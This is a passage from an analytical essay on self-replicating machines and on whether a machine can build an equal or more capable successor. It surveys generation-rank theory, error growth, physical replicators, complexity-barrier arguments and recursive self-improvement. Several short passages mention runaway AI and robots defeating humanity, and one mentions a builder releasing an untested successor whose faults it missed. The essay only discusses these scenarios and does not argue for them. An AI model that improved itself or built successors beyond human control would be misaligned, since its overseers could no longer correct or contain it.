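| None | No limit from imports | 102,400 tons |

With a fixed supply of imports, exponential growth always gives way to steady growth, and a smaller imported share only delays the change.

Closure by mass can also be misleading. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a survey of the field, quotes a writer named Friedman, who points out that it takes many tons of equipment to make a few ounces of microchips. Freitas and Merkle put the ratio at about 35,000 to 1. A factory could therefore make 99.99% of its own mass and still lack the microchips that control its other parts.

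Some designers would deliberately make a replicator depend on outside supplies. The lunar replicator in *To evolve or not to evolve* would rely on Earth for sodium and chlorine, which are scarce on the Moon, so that people could stop it from spreading by cutting off the supply.

### Generation rank

In *The von Neumann threshold of self-reproducing systems*, Kabamba, Owens and Ulsoy (2011) proved a result close to the degeneracy claim, along with the exception to it. They measured a machine by its ability to produce machines that can produce other machines, and so on through later generations.

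Menezes and Kabamba (2008), in *On the Seeding of Self-Reproducing Systems*, set out the definitions. The theory starts with a set of machines M, a set of resources R and a function G. If machine *x* can use resource *r* to make *y*, then

*y* = G(*x*, *r*)

The outcome *y* may be another machine or something useless. The next step is to sort the machines into sets, one inside another:

- M₀ contains all the machines.
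- Mᵢ₊₁ contains every machine that can make at least one machine in Mᵢ.

A machine that belongs to Mᵢ but not to Mᵢ₊₁ has generation rank *i*. A car can't make any machine, so its rank is 0. An assembly line that makes only cars has rank 1, and a plant whose highest-ranked product is such an assembly line has rank 2.

To see why rank falls, suppose the plant of rank 2 could make another machine of rank 2. That machine would belong to M₂, so the plant would belong to M₃ and have a rank of at least 3, which is a contradiction. The plant's best possible offspring therefore has rank 1. That machine's offspring have rank 0 at best, and the line ends there. The same reasoning applies to every machine that drops out of the sets at some point, and its descendants can never regain the lost rank.

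The exception is a machine that never drops out. If there are finitely many kinds of machine, the sets stop shrinking after some number of steps, ρ, called the von Neumann rank threshold. Every machine still in the set M*ρ* has full rank and can make at least one machine in that set, possibly a copy of itself. A machine can have offspring of its own rank if and only if that rank reaches ρ. Because there are finitely many kinds, an endless line of descendants must eventually repeat one, so at least one full-rank machine can produce its own kind, directly or through other machines.

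Menezes and Kabamba applied the theory to a robot made of LEGO parts that sets up assembly stations and uses them to build a copy of itself. They counted anything made of two or more joined components as a machine, which gave nine machines. Five of these, such as a chassis waiting in position, have rank 0. Two assembly stations have rank 1, the robot with a gripper attached has rank 2, and the plain robot has full rank, so they put the threshold at 3. However, their calculation omits a step they list, in which the robot with the gripper turns back into the plain robot. If that step is included, both versions of the robot have full rank and the threshold is 2. The robot can reproduce either way, but the threshold depends on how the analyst describes the process.

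Rank is different from complexity and capability. An airliner has rank 0, while a bacterium has full rank. A machine of rank 2 could still make something with more parts or more skill than itself, and von Neumann's constructor keeps full rank when its offspring gains the extra machine D. Much of the theorem follows directly from how the sets are defined. Under the theorem, a machine whose line must die out can never build one whose line can continue. This does not prevent human engineers from building one, because their own line can continue.

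Kabamba and colleagues also derived the least information needed to specify a machine whose descendants won't degenerate, and the length of the shortest description of such a machine in a given language. These thresholds depend on the surroundings too. If all nine LEGO machines were equally likely, identifying the one that Menezes and Kabamba gave full rank would take only about 3.2 bits, because the system already contains the parts and the stations.

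### Errors that grow

An online comment, *Some notes on self-replicating machines*, makes a more practical version of the degeneracy claim, based on precision. It argues that moving a few wires into a crude machine takes far more dexterity than the machine has.

Kabamba and colleagues simulated a case of this kind, in which a two-jointed robot arm working on a flat surface assembles another arm from its components. Reproduction succeeds if every component ends up within an allowed distance of its proper position. But an arm with slightly misplaced components places the next arm's components less accurately, so the errors can grow until reproduction fails. When the researchers let the arm sense and correct its errors, the degeneration stopped. The rank and information thresholds predicted both outcomes.

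For example, suppose the first arm has an error of 0.1 millimetres, each generation's error is one and a half times its parent's, and the limit is 1 millimetre. The fifth generation is within the limit at 0.76 millimetres, but the sixth exceeds it at 1.14. The NASA team had proposed a "fertility test", in which a robot's replica must build a replica of its own. These arms would pass that test, even though their descendants would be too inaccurate a few generations later.

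So the degeneracy claim holds for machines that copy without checking their work and whose errors accumulate, but not for machines that can check it against a standard that doesn't wear out with each copy. Toolmakers, for instance, have long made very flat plates by rubbing three of them against one another in turn, without needing a flatter plate.

### The machine and its surroundings

Freitas and Merkle argue that nobody can say whether a machine replicates without specifying what it receives. They call the opposite view the "fallacy of the substrate". By their account, the NASA team's fuse-inserting robot does replicate. They also reject the idea that a true replicator must work from raw, disordered material.

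Their best evidence is an experiment that the microbiologist Sol Spiegelman carried out in the 1960s. Spiegelman put the genetic material of a virus, an RNA molecule 4,500 units long, into a test tube. He kept supplying the enzyme that copies it and the loose units it is made of. Within seventy generations, strands of only 220 units, about 5% of the original length, had replaced all the others. They had lost the instructions for the virus's coat, which they did not need in the tube, and for the copying enzyme, which Spiegelman supplied. This made them better replicators in the tube, where they copied themselves extremely fast, but they could not survive outside it.

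Whether a machine can replicate also depends on the laws that govern its surroundings. Cotler and colleagues (2025), in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, constructed a grid world in which machines can carry out any computation but none can replicate in a non-trivial way. Laws that allow any computation therefore don't guarantee that machines can build copies of themselves.

Freitas and Merkle are right about the definition, but under it replication is easier to achieve and less informative. The phases in the NASA team's plan for developing a replicator can be used to grade such results. In Phase A, a robot assembles a copy of itself from finished parts. In Phase B, it also makes other products. In Phase C, it gets only metal bars, sheets and similar stock, and has to make the parts and the machines that make them. In Phase D, it starts from soil and ore.

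### What engineers have built

In 1957, the British geneticist Lionel Penrose demonstrated a simple mechanical replicator made of hooked wooden blocks in a tray. Loose blocks stayed separate when the tray was shaken, but if it already held a linked pair, other blocks hooked together in the same arrangement. The pair served as the pattern, but Penrose had to supply the finished blocks and the motion. According to Freitas and Merkle, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane had inferred in 1954 that a replicator might need about 100,000 parts. Penrose's blocks and similar devices needed no more than about a dozen, but they disprove Haldane's figure only for surroundings that provide such well-shaped parts.

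Freitas and Merkle date the first fully automatic replicator of visible size to 2002. Suthakorn, Cushing and Chirikjian built it from LEGO, and it moved along tracks to assemble a copy of itself from ready-made pieces. *Robotic self-replication* (Lee and Chirikjian, 2007) describes a later robot that put together six finished subsystems.

In 2005 a team at Cornell University built robots from identical motorised cubes, each about 10 centimetres across. A small tower of cubes bent over, picked up more cubes that people had left for it, and stacked them into a second tower. Because a tower can't reach over another of the same height, the second tower had to help finish its own construction. In the same year, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made electronic tiles that drifted on a cushion of air and latched together to copy a short string of tiles. In both systems, each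 cube or tile already contained most of the machinery.

All these robots assemble parts that people made, so they belong in Phase A. A Columbia University team went further in 2025 with robots made of magnetic bars. These robots could grow and repair themselves using bars they found or took from other robots, but they still couldn't make the bars.

Robots that copy their own control electronics are rarer. *Toward Self-Replication of Robot Control Circuitry by Self-Inspection* describes a system that copied a transistor circuit by examining the original, without stored instructions, much as in Laing's abstract machine. A larger electromechanical system around the circuit did the physical work. At the time, nobody had built von Neumann's universal constructor as a robot.

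The RepRap, an open-source 3D printer, makes a substantial fraction of its own parts, according to IEEE's *Self-replicating Machines*. It makes them from plastic stock, so it does some of the work of Phase C. But people have to supply the motors, electronics and metal rods and assemble the new printer, so it fails Phase A.

Factories have gone further. In 1998 the Japanese company Fanuc opened an automated plant where large two-armed robots built about 1,000 smaller robots a year from parts, with little human help. The small robots were not copies of the large ones, but another part of the plant apparently assembled the large robots automatically too.

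One of biologists' two approaches to the problem is to build a cell-like system from separate molecules. In *A partially self-regenerating synthetic cell*, researchers mixed DNA with the molecular machinery that reads it and makes proteins. The mixture remade up to seven of the proteins in that machinery at once, while a small device kept supplying nutrients and energy. A complete version would also have to remake its RNA components and the proteins that copy its DNA.

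The other approach is to start with a living cell and remove whatever it can do without. In 2016 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute produced a bacterium with only 473 genes by making a shortened genome in the laboratory and putting it into an existing cell. The genome's 531,000 base pairs amount to about a million bits. The cell grows and divides on its own, but it needs a broth rich in nutrients that a tougher bacterium would make for itself. The researchers built this working replicator without knowing what 149 of its genes did. They kept those genes because cells without them died or grew badly.

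### Whether full closure is possible

No robot or factory yet designed can copy itself from raw materials without human help. Most of the robots don't make any of their own parts, and the printers that do can't assemble those parts. *Are self replicating machines feasible* calls the need for nearly 100% closure in matter, energy and information the most critical issue for a self-replicating factory.

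But there is no sign of a barrier in principle. Some common bacteria need only sugar, a nitrogen source and a few mineral salts to make every part of themselves. Freitas and Merkle argue that an industrial country can make nearly all the machines it uses. Even a single site can turn raw materials into complex machines. The complex that Henry Ford built near Detroit from 1918 onwards took in iron ore, coal and rubber, made its own steel, glass, tires and engines, and turned out finished cars.

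The obvious objection is that economies contain people, who do most of the controlling and must also reproduce. Freitas and Merkle reply that if medicine could stop ageing, an economy could last indefinitely without anyone having children. They add that a system which produces its own structure is self-replicating no matter who controls it. The first reply depends on medicine that doesn't exist, and the second on a choice of definition. An economy does show that a set of machines can have matter and energy closure, but not that machines can do all the controlling, repairing and designing that people do in it.

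Freitas and Merkle think computer viruses prove that full information closure is possible, because the viruses copy themselves without supervision. But a computer virus relies on an operating system that other people wrote, and under Freitas and Merkle's own rule those surroundings have to count. A bacterium is better evidence, because it carries its own instructions and the machinery to read them.

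The gap has closed more slowly than some enthusiasts expected. Freitas and Merkle noted that 45 years separated Penrose's blocks from the automatic LEGO replicator. They suggested that if a similar interval followed the first hand-assembled microscopic replicators of the early 1970s, the first general-purpose molecular factory would arrive between 2015 and 2019. No such factory appeared, though the forecast was weak because it relied on a single earlier interval.

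## 2007 to 2026: the argument that cost grows without bound

A sceptic could use the unbounded-cost argument to explain why physical replicators have progressed slowly. On that view, engineers will keep getting closer to a machine that can build something as complex as itself, but will never succeed in making one.

### Bach's complexity barrier

Bach's 2007 essay answered forecasts that AI would soon redesign itself and leave people behind. He started from a tester's experience that more complex technology is more likely to break down. He observed that people have written programs but no program has written a person, and attributed this to people being far more sophisticated. He argued that a "master program" that threatened to take over from humanity would need an even more masterful program to debug it, which would need another, and so on. Bach called this obstacle the Complexity Barrier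 and predicted that the energy and resources needed to overcome it "will approach infinity".

Only the debugging regress puts the barrier at the builder's own level. Breakdown would make complex things expensive for every builder, however capable.

Bach made some concessions in his replies to readers. When a reader named Andrew pointed out that airliners had become both more complex and safer since the 1950s, Bach agreed that complexity alone doesn't necessarily make a machine unreliable. He credited the safer flights to huge investment, including research on simplifying the pilots' work. He compared complexity to an elephant that can grow until it costs more to keep than it is worth. This is a much weaker claim, because a project can stop being worth its cost long before the cost becomes infinite. He told another reader that he hoped for a gradual singularity, in which people patiently overcame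 the reliability problems one after another, which would be impossible if the cost were infinite.

Yampolskiy's *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* gives a version of the argument based on self-understanding. A squirrel can't understand how a squirrel's brain works, and a machine might likewise be unable to understand itself. As a machine becomes more complex, it may need exponentially more intelligence to understand itself, so a machine that began with a complete understanding of itself could lose it by improving. Yampolskiy calls this the Munchausen obstacle, after the baron who said he had pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. He also suspects that intelligence, like mass and speed, behaves in unfamiliar ways at the extremes.

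### What law would be needed

Let *x* be the product's complexity divided by the builder's. The unbounded-cost argument is that the cost goes to infinity as *x* approaches 1.

Relativity has a law of this form. The total energy of a moving object is its energy at rest multiplied by

γ = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

where *v* is its speed and *c* is the speed of light. The factor is 2.3 at 0.9*c*, 7.1 at 0.99*c* and 22.4 at 0.999*c*. Each further nine roughly triples it, and no finite amount of energy brings the object to *c*.

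Physicists have better reasons for believing in this limit than the increasing energy needed for acceleration. The formula follows from a well-tested theory, and particle accelerators routinely confirm it by giving protons thousands of times their rest energy while their speed hardly changes. The limit is also the same for every object and every way of pushing it, so a stronger rocket doesn't raise it.

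Under the proposed law for complexity, by contrast, each builder would have its own limit. A product of complexity 100 would have an infinite cost for a builder of complexity 100 but a finite cost for a builder of complexity 200, even though the parts and the finished object are identical. The infinite cost would therefore have to come from some fact about builders that holds whatever method they use, rather than from the physics of the product. Neither Bach nor Yampolskiy identifies such a fact or offers a formula.

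The computer scientist Toby Walsh also mentions the speed of light in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), a sceptical essay on runaway AI. He argues that physical laws limit every thinking machine. He sees no reason to suppose that human intelligence is at or near the limit, and equally little reason to think the limit must be far above it.

### The heat of a dividing bacterium

When a bacterium divides, it makes another bacterium about as complex as itself, so *x* is 1. In *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (2012), the physicist Jeremy England calculated the least heat that division can produce. He compared a system containing one bacterium and its food with the same system one division later, when it contains two bacteria.

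At the scale of atoms, every process can in principle run backwards. For any sequence of atomic movements, the chance of the reverse sequence divided by the chance of the forward one is e^(−*Q*/*kT*). Here *Q* is the heat the forward sequence releases, *T* is the temperature and *k* is a constant of physics. A process that releases a lot of heat is therefore very unlikely to undo itself. England averaged over all the arrangements of atoms that count as one bacterium or two, and found that

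*Q*/*kT* ≥ ln(1/*p*) − Δ*S*

Here *p* is the chance that one of the two bacteria turns back into food within one division time. Δ*S* is the change in the system's internal entropy, roughly its disorder.

To estimate *p*, England used the peptide bonds that hold proteins together. An *E. coli* bacterium has about 1.6 billion of them. A bond lasts around 600 years in water before it breaks by itself, while the cell divides in 20 minutes. The chance that all the bonds break in that time is extremely small, but it is still larger than the chance that the whole cell turns back into food, so it gives a minimum for the heat released, about 75 *kT* per bond. The entropy change adds at most 10 *kT* per bond. The measured heat is 220 *kT* per bond, less than three times the minimum. For the version England published in 2013, MIT News' *How quickly can a bacterium grow* puts the actual heat at up to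 about six times the minimum.

The measured heat is about 1.5 billionths of a joule per division, so one food calorie equals the heat from nearly three trillion divisions.

England's minimum depends on how large the copy is, how fast it forms and how long it lasts, but not on how complex it is compared with its parent. For example, a self-copying RNA molecule that doubles its numbers every hour has to release at least 7 kilocalories per mole, and the reaction that forms it releases about 10. If the same reaction used DNA, which is far more durable, the minimum would be 16, more than the reaction can supply. The minimum would be infinite for a copy that never decayed, but it rises very slowly with lifetime. Each doubling of the molecule's lifetime adds only about 0.4 kilocalories per mole.

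Physicists disagree about how much this bound means. Many readers have taken it as a universal link between the heat a replicator produces and the rates at which it multiplies and decays. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, argues that no such link exists. Suppose each member of a population of *n* replicators copies itself at a fixed rate *g* and turns back into its ingredients at a fixed rate δ. Extending England's reasoning to any population size, the entropy that each copy produces, counting the surroundings, must be at least

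ln(*g*/δ) + ln *n*

Because *n* can be arbitrarily large, the entropy per copy would have to be infinite. Kolchinsky concludes that no physically possible replicator has both fixed rates. Replicators can instead decay into waste, in which case copying and decay are separate processes and the rate of one cannot be inferred from the heat of the other.

Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, had earlier derived England's relation differently and judged that it rested on serious physical ideas. Kolchinsky also accepts the general inequality and objects only to its use for replicators. The objection affects the minimum heat but not the measured heat, which is finite in either case.

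The unbounded-cost argument is false for copying. Von Neumann's universal constructor had already suggested this, since it builds its equal in a finite number of steps. But copying and von Neumann's construction both start from an existing plan, so neither shows how much work it takes to design an equal.

### Builders that make tools

The argument also assumes that a builder's complexity is fixed. Suppose a product costs 1/(1 − *x*) units, where *x* is the product's complexity divided by the builder's, so that no builder working alone can make its own equal at finite cost. The builder first makes a tool a fifth as complex as itself, which costs 1.25 units. If their complexities add, the builder and tool together are 1.2 times as complex as the builder alone. For this pair, a product as complex as the original builder has an *x* of 0.83 and costs 6 units, which brings the total to 7.25 units.

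A defender could reply that a tool adds nothing, since everything in it came from the builder. That is roughly true if complexity is measured by description length. But on that measure a self-printing program reaches an *x* of 1 in a finite number of steps, so the conclusion that cost grows without bound fails even if the assumption holds.

Builders also work together, as when thousands of engineers design an airliner that none of them could design alone. If "the builder" means one engineer, people pass the barrier all the time. If it means all the engineers with their computers and factories, the barrier is far beyond what any individual could build. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern makes a similar point about machines in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. A large technology company controls millions of processor cores and can compute things that nobody with a single computer could. An AI can also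 run as many copies of itself as the available hardware allows.

### Breakdown and the error rate

Breakdown is still a fair worry, because a machine with more parts has more that can fail. Von Neumann addressed this in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures he gave in January 1952 and published in 1956. He assumed that each simple switching element gives the wrong output with a small probability ε, independently of the others.

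Without protection, errors accumulate. If a memory element renews its contents at every step with an ε of 1%, the chance that it still holds the right value after 100 steps is about 57%, hardly better than a coin toss.

One remedy is to run three copies of a machine and take a majority vote. If each copy is wrong with probability η, and the element that counts the votes can also fail, the result is wrong with probability

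ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

With an ε of 1%, a single vote reduces an error rate of 5% to about 1.7%. Voting works only if ε is below one sixth. Above that, repeated voting moves the error rate towards 50%, however accurate the copies were at the start.

With voting at every stage, each further step in a calculation triples the number of elements needed. Von Neumann worked out that 160 steps would take about 2 × 10⁷⁶ elements, roughly the number of electrons in the universe. Someone who knew only this method might well have concluded that machines could not get past a certain level of complexity.

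His better method, multiplexing, sends each signal along a bundle of *N* lines instead of one. The bundle means "yes" if at least 93% of its lines are active and "no" if at most 7% are. After every operation, extra elements bring the bundle back towards having all or none of its lines active. This multiplies the number of elements by 3*N*, but longer calculations need only slightly larger bundles. For elements that fail once in 200 operations, he gave the chances of malfunction shown below. Michael Godfrey, who edited the lectures in 2010, found that von Neumann's formula gives somewhat higher figures.

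| Lines in a bundle | Chance of malfunction, von Neumann | Chance of malfunction, Godfrey |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 × 10⁻² | 3.0 × 10⁻² |
| 2,000 | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 3.1 × 10⁻³ |
| 5,000 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 20,000 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 25,000 | 1.2 × 10⁻²³ | 5.5 × 10⁻²³ |

Von Neumann's example was a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes that should run for about eight hours between errors. The tubes operate 14 trillion times in that period, so each bundle needs about 14,000 lines. Bundles of 17,500 lines would make the computer 1,600 times more reliable. He admitted that such numbers were impractical with the technology of his day.

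A computer that performs ten times as many operations needs about 1,100 more lines in each bundle, an increase of 8%. The total number of lines therefore grows only a little faster than the machine, and it does not jump when the machine becomes as complex as its builder.

The bundle size needed to make the machine reliable does grow without limit as the error rate of the parts, ε, approaches 1.07% from below. At or above that rate, no bundle is large enough. The exact threshold depends on the method. Von Neumann's proof for the voting method required an ε below 0.73%.

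The result also assumes that elements fail independently, which von Neumann called unrealistic. Three copies of a program contain the same bug, so they give the same wrong answer. This matters for Bach's case because multiplexing protects against noise and wear but not against design mistakes, which are a large part of what software testers look for.

The chemist Manfred Eigen found a comparable threshold for genomes in 1971. Suppose a genome has *L* letters, and each letter has a chance *u* of changing when the genome is copied. The whole genome comes out right with a probability of about e^(−*uL*). If the best version reproduces σ times as fast as its mutants, it can hold its own only while σe^(−*uL*) is greater than 1, which means that

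*L* < ln σ / *u*

With a σ of 10, selection can maintain a genome of up to about 230 letters if there is one error in every 100 letters, or about 2,300 if there is one in every 1,000. Beyond that length, mutants displace the best version however many offspring it has.

Eigen's formula doesn't include the parent's complexity either. A genome below the limit can produce its equal indefinitely, and more accurate copying raises the limit. But early life may have faced a circular problem, because the enzymes that make copying accurate need a long genome to encode them, and a long genome needs accurate copying. This problem resembles von Neumann's critical size more than Bach's barrier. Life got past it, since organisms with genomes of millions of letters exist, but biologists still debate how.

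Yampolskiy worries that errors could build up in a similar way in self-improving software. Bugs that do no harm at first are hard to detect, so they could accumulate over many generations until the system breaks down or misjudges its successors. That could happen, but how soon depends on how well each generation tests the next.

### Whether a checker must be better than what it checks

The debugging regress depends on the assumption that checking something takes more ability than making it, which is often false. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some work by hand, but anyone who can multiply can quickly confirm that 89 × 97 is right.

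A far larger example came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about how the prime numbers are distributed. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the work took about six weeks, and the proof is about 17 million lines of code long, too long for anyone to check by hand. The code is in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

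The day after Alpöge released the proof, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it as correct. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that one checking program accepted it in about 28 minutes and another in about three. Some other checks took longer, and two that used Lean's official checker were still running on 22 November, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, although that checker had already accepted each file separately.

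Checking a proof is much easier than finding one because the checker doesn't have to come up with any ideas. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean, the kernel, verifies proofs by testing each step against basic rules of logic. The kernel could not have found the proofs it checks, and it doesn't have to grow when proofs get longer.

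The kernel could also have bugs, so it needs checking too, but this regress leads to smaller programs instead of more masterful ones. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. This also addresses the gap in von Neumann's result, where identical copies share their mistakes. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Those proofs need checking too, so some trust is always needed, but it is trust in short programs that people can read.

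A checker confirms only that a proof establishes a particular formal statement, and people have to check that the statement means what they intended. In this case, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had publicly described the statement more than a year earlier, so Alpöge did not write the statement that his own proof had to establish.

Bach could fairly answer that nobody has a statement like that for intelligence. He chose "true" for every question in an online IQ test and was rated between 85 and 99, which shows how poor a substitute can be. His main objection was the lack of a workable test plan, which is a stronger argument than his prediction about energy. Yampolskiy adds that a change may make a system better at chess and worse at poker, and that nobody knows how to test for intelligence above the tester's own level. He also cites Rice's theorem, which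 proves that no single procedure can determine whether any possible program has a given interesting behaviour.

But a builder can choose designs that are easy to test instead of judging every possible program, and many tests don't require the tester to be as good as the candidate. Samuel could tell that his checkers program had become the better player because it beat him, though its wins could not show whether it had a rare fault that never came up in those games. So the regress fails for tasks whose results are easy to check. For vaguer goals, a builder can still keep the cost finite by releasing a successor it has not fully tested, but it then risks releasing one with faults it missed.

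### Problems that grow faster than computers

Another version of the argument relies on computational complexity theory, which studies how fast the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size, such as its square or cube. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Most researchers expect that P and NP differ, which would make some solutions much harder to find than to check, but nobody has proved that they do.

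This version doesn't combine well with the debugging regress. The hardness argument is much weaker if finding a design is about as easy as checking one. But if finding is much harder, a builder can hope to check a successor that was very hard to design.

The writer Ramez Naam, whom Gwern quotes at length, noted that computing power per dollar has risen trillions-fold since the 1950s, yet simulating molecules is still hard because the computation required grows so steeply with their size. He supposed that the difficulty of designing an intelligence rises with the square of its level. By his calculation, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a new AI only "70% as intelligent as itself".

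This figure doesn't fit his own example. It seems to assume that a team of level 1 can design only an AI of level 1, since an AI of level 2 could then design only one of level √2, or 1.41, which is 70% of 2. But the team in the example built an AI of level 2. If that took the team a year, an AI of level 2 could handle twice the difficulty in a year and design one of level 2.83. With a year each, the next two designs would reach 3.36 and 3.67, and later ones would level off near 4, four times the level of the original builders.

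The plateau also depends on giving every generation the same resources. If each one gets twice as much time or computing power as the last, the levels are 2, 4, 8 and 16. Gwern objects to this assumption and points out that an AI can always "design" its exact equal by copying itself.

Walsh gives a similar example, in which each generation improves by half as much as the one before, so the system never gets past twice its original intelligence. He also quotes Paul Allen and Mark Greaves on a "complexity brake" that slows research as it goes deeper. He argues that even exponential progress in computing is not enough for the hardest problems. For example, if a problem of size *n* takes 2ⁿ steps, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle a size only about 10 larger. No increase in speed would let a program solve the halting problem.

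All this is correct, but it limits the size of the problems anyone can solve and creates no special barrier at a machine's own level. Walsh did not think there was one. He was arguing against runaway self-improvement, and in the same essay he expected AI to exceed human intelligence within 30 or 40 years.

Gwern's main reply is that the theory usually concerns exact answers in the worst case, while useful work seldom needs either. A standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route that visits every city in a set and returns to the start. No known method solves every large case quickly, but researchers have found the best route through one set of 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had found a route through 1.9 million places that was at most 0.05% longer than the best possible. A builder can also change the problem, for example by putting markers on the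 floor for a warehouse robot that is poor at finding its way.

The same limits apply to people. Gwern also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who observes that robots would need only better methods than people have, not perfect ones, to defeat humanity. Small advantages can also add up. Gwern uses the ratings of a leading chess program and of Magnus Carlsen at his best to calculate that the program would win about 94% of single games and 99.8% of five-game matches against him.

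Some limits in this theory are only conjectures. Gwern's list of ways round the hardness argument includes the possibility that a widely believed conjecture is false, and in October 2026 one of the best known, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, turned out to be false. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed it around 1999. It concerned a problem called 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of "true" or "false" for each of *n* variables satisfies a long list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. Better methods existed, but all still took exponential time, and the hypothesis was that every possible method must do so.

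On 26 October, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their AI models had refuted it. As UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* describes it, OpenAI's algorithm even counts the solutions exactly. Aaronson (2026) gives the running time as roughly

e^(*n*/√log *n*)

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than *n*, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. OpenAI also released a machine-checked proof in Lean. It proves a slightly weaker bound that is still enough, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*.

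The result doesn't make large problems easy. Taken at face value, with natural logarithms, Aaronson's formula gives about 10¹⁶⁵ steps for 1,000 variables. The running time is far from polynomial, so P versus NP remains open. In an interview for The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Impagliazzo said he expected almost no one outside the field to be affected immediately. Ryan Williams, who had long doubted the hypothesis, thought the result opened the way to much more efficient computing in many settings.

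Hundreds of studies had relied on this supposed limit for about a quarter of a century before machines found a way past it, so other limits cited in the hardness argument may also be less firm than they seem. A proof that P and NP differ would be firmer, but it would apply to people and machines alike, and it would still not show that cost grows without bound as a machine approaches its builder's level.

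### Designing an equal with full understanding

In one version of the argument, the cost does grow without bound as the product's complexity approaches the builder's. Suppose a builder has to design its product from scratch and keep a complete model of it in its own memory. Let *x* be the product's complexity as a fraction of the builder's. If the builder has 100 units of memory, the model takes up 100*x* of them and leaves 100(1 − *x*) for thinking. At an *x* of 0.9 the builder has 10 units to work with, and at 0.99 it has one. If the time it needs is inversely proportional to this working space, the cost is proportional to 1/(1 − *x*), which becomes infinite at *x* = 1.

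This is close to Hayek's claim that no brain can fully explain anything as complex as itself. Yampolskiy reaches a similar conclusion about a machine that simulates itself. The machine's model of itself would fill its whole memory, leaving nowhere to record the result. Adding external memory wouldn't help, because it would become part of the machine, and the model would have to include it too.

That last step applies only to a machine modelling itself. A builder designing a separate machine can use a notebook without making that machine more complicated. It can also shorten the model wherever the design repeats itself, or work on one part at a time. The asymptote therefore arises only if the builder works alone and unaided on a design it cannot compress or divide. Human engineers don't work like that, and an AI with access to storage wouldn't have to.

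The argument requires a builder that both starts from scratch and understands everything. Bacteria don't start from scratch, and evolution produced brains without understanding. Full understanding is the harder condition to satisfy, and builders can do without it. According to Techno-Science, Alpöge directed the search for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis but does not yet understand all of its arguments. ENTER.CO reports that no human understands the proof yet, and quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who thinks it is extremely likely to be correct.

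Lean can make up for this in mathematics because the statement to prove is exact. A builder that makes a more capable AI without understanding it has no exact statement to check the AI against, and may not be able to predict what the AI will do. Understanding can still come later, and it may become easier. Mathematicians are trying to turn the 17 million lines into shorter explanations that specialists can follow.

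## 2010 to 2026: diminishing returns and recursive self-improvement

The unbounded-cost argument does not hold for a machine that can build its equal or better at a finite cost. How much later generations improve, once each successor becomes the builder, is a separate question. Each generation might improve on its predecessor by more than the one before did, by the same amount, or by so little that the total improvement stays small.

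Good (1966) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by declaring that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined it as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Many writers who quote the passage omit its last condition, that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

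In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into an argument with explicit premises. He starts with AI₁, the first machine more intelligent than any person, and its designer, AI₀, who may be human. AI₁ designs AI₂, which designs AI₃, and so on. The argument depends on his proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If AI₁ is 10% more intelligent than AI₀, it can design something at least 10% more intelligent than AI₀ could, and so at least 10% more intelligent than itself. At 10% a generation, the 49th machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as AI₀.

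Chalmers points out that the thesis need only hold for a hundred generations or so, and for one family of designs. He also restates the argument without the word "intelligence", for readers who doubt that intelligence is a single quantity. Programming ability could take its place, provided that better programmers can write programs that program better than they do.

Chalmers separates methods of creating intelligence that people can extend from those they can't. Biological reproduction reliably creates human-level intelligence, but doing it better does not produce geniuses. Simulating a brain neuron by neuron has the same drawback, because a more exact simulation only matches the original brain more closely.

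### The curve and the diagonal

A graph makes the competing positions easier to compare. The horizontal axis shows the parent's capability, *c*. The vertical axis shows *f(c)*, the capability of the best new design that the parent can produce with a fixed amount of time and resources. The diagonal line *f(c)* = *c* marks where a successor is as capable as its parent.

Under the degeneracy claim, the whole curve lies below the diagonal. Von Neumann's threshold is a point where the curve rises above the diagonal, so machines to the left of it build machines weaker than themselves and machines to the right build stronger ones. A plateau is a later point where the curve crosses back below. Machines just short of it build stronger machines, machines beyond it build weaker ones, and a line of descent that gets close to it settles there. Under the proportionality thesis, the curve never crosses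 back. With gains of 10% a generation, it is the straight line *f(c)* = 1.1*c*.

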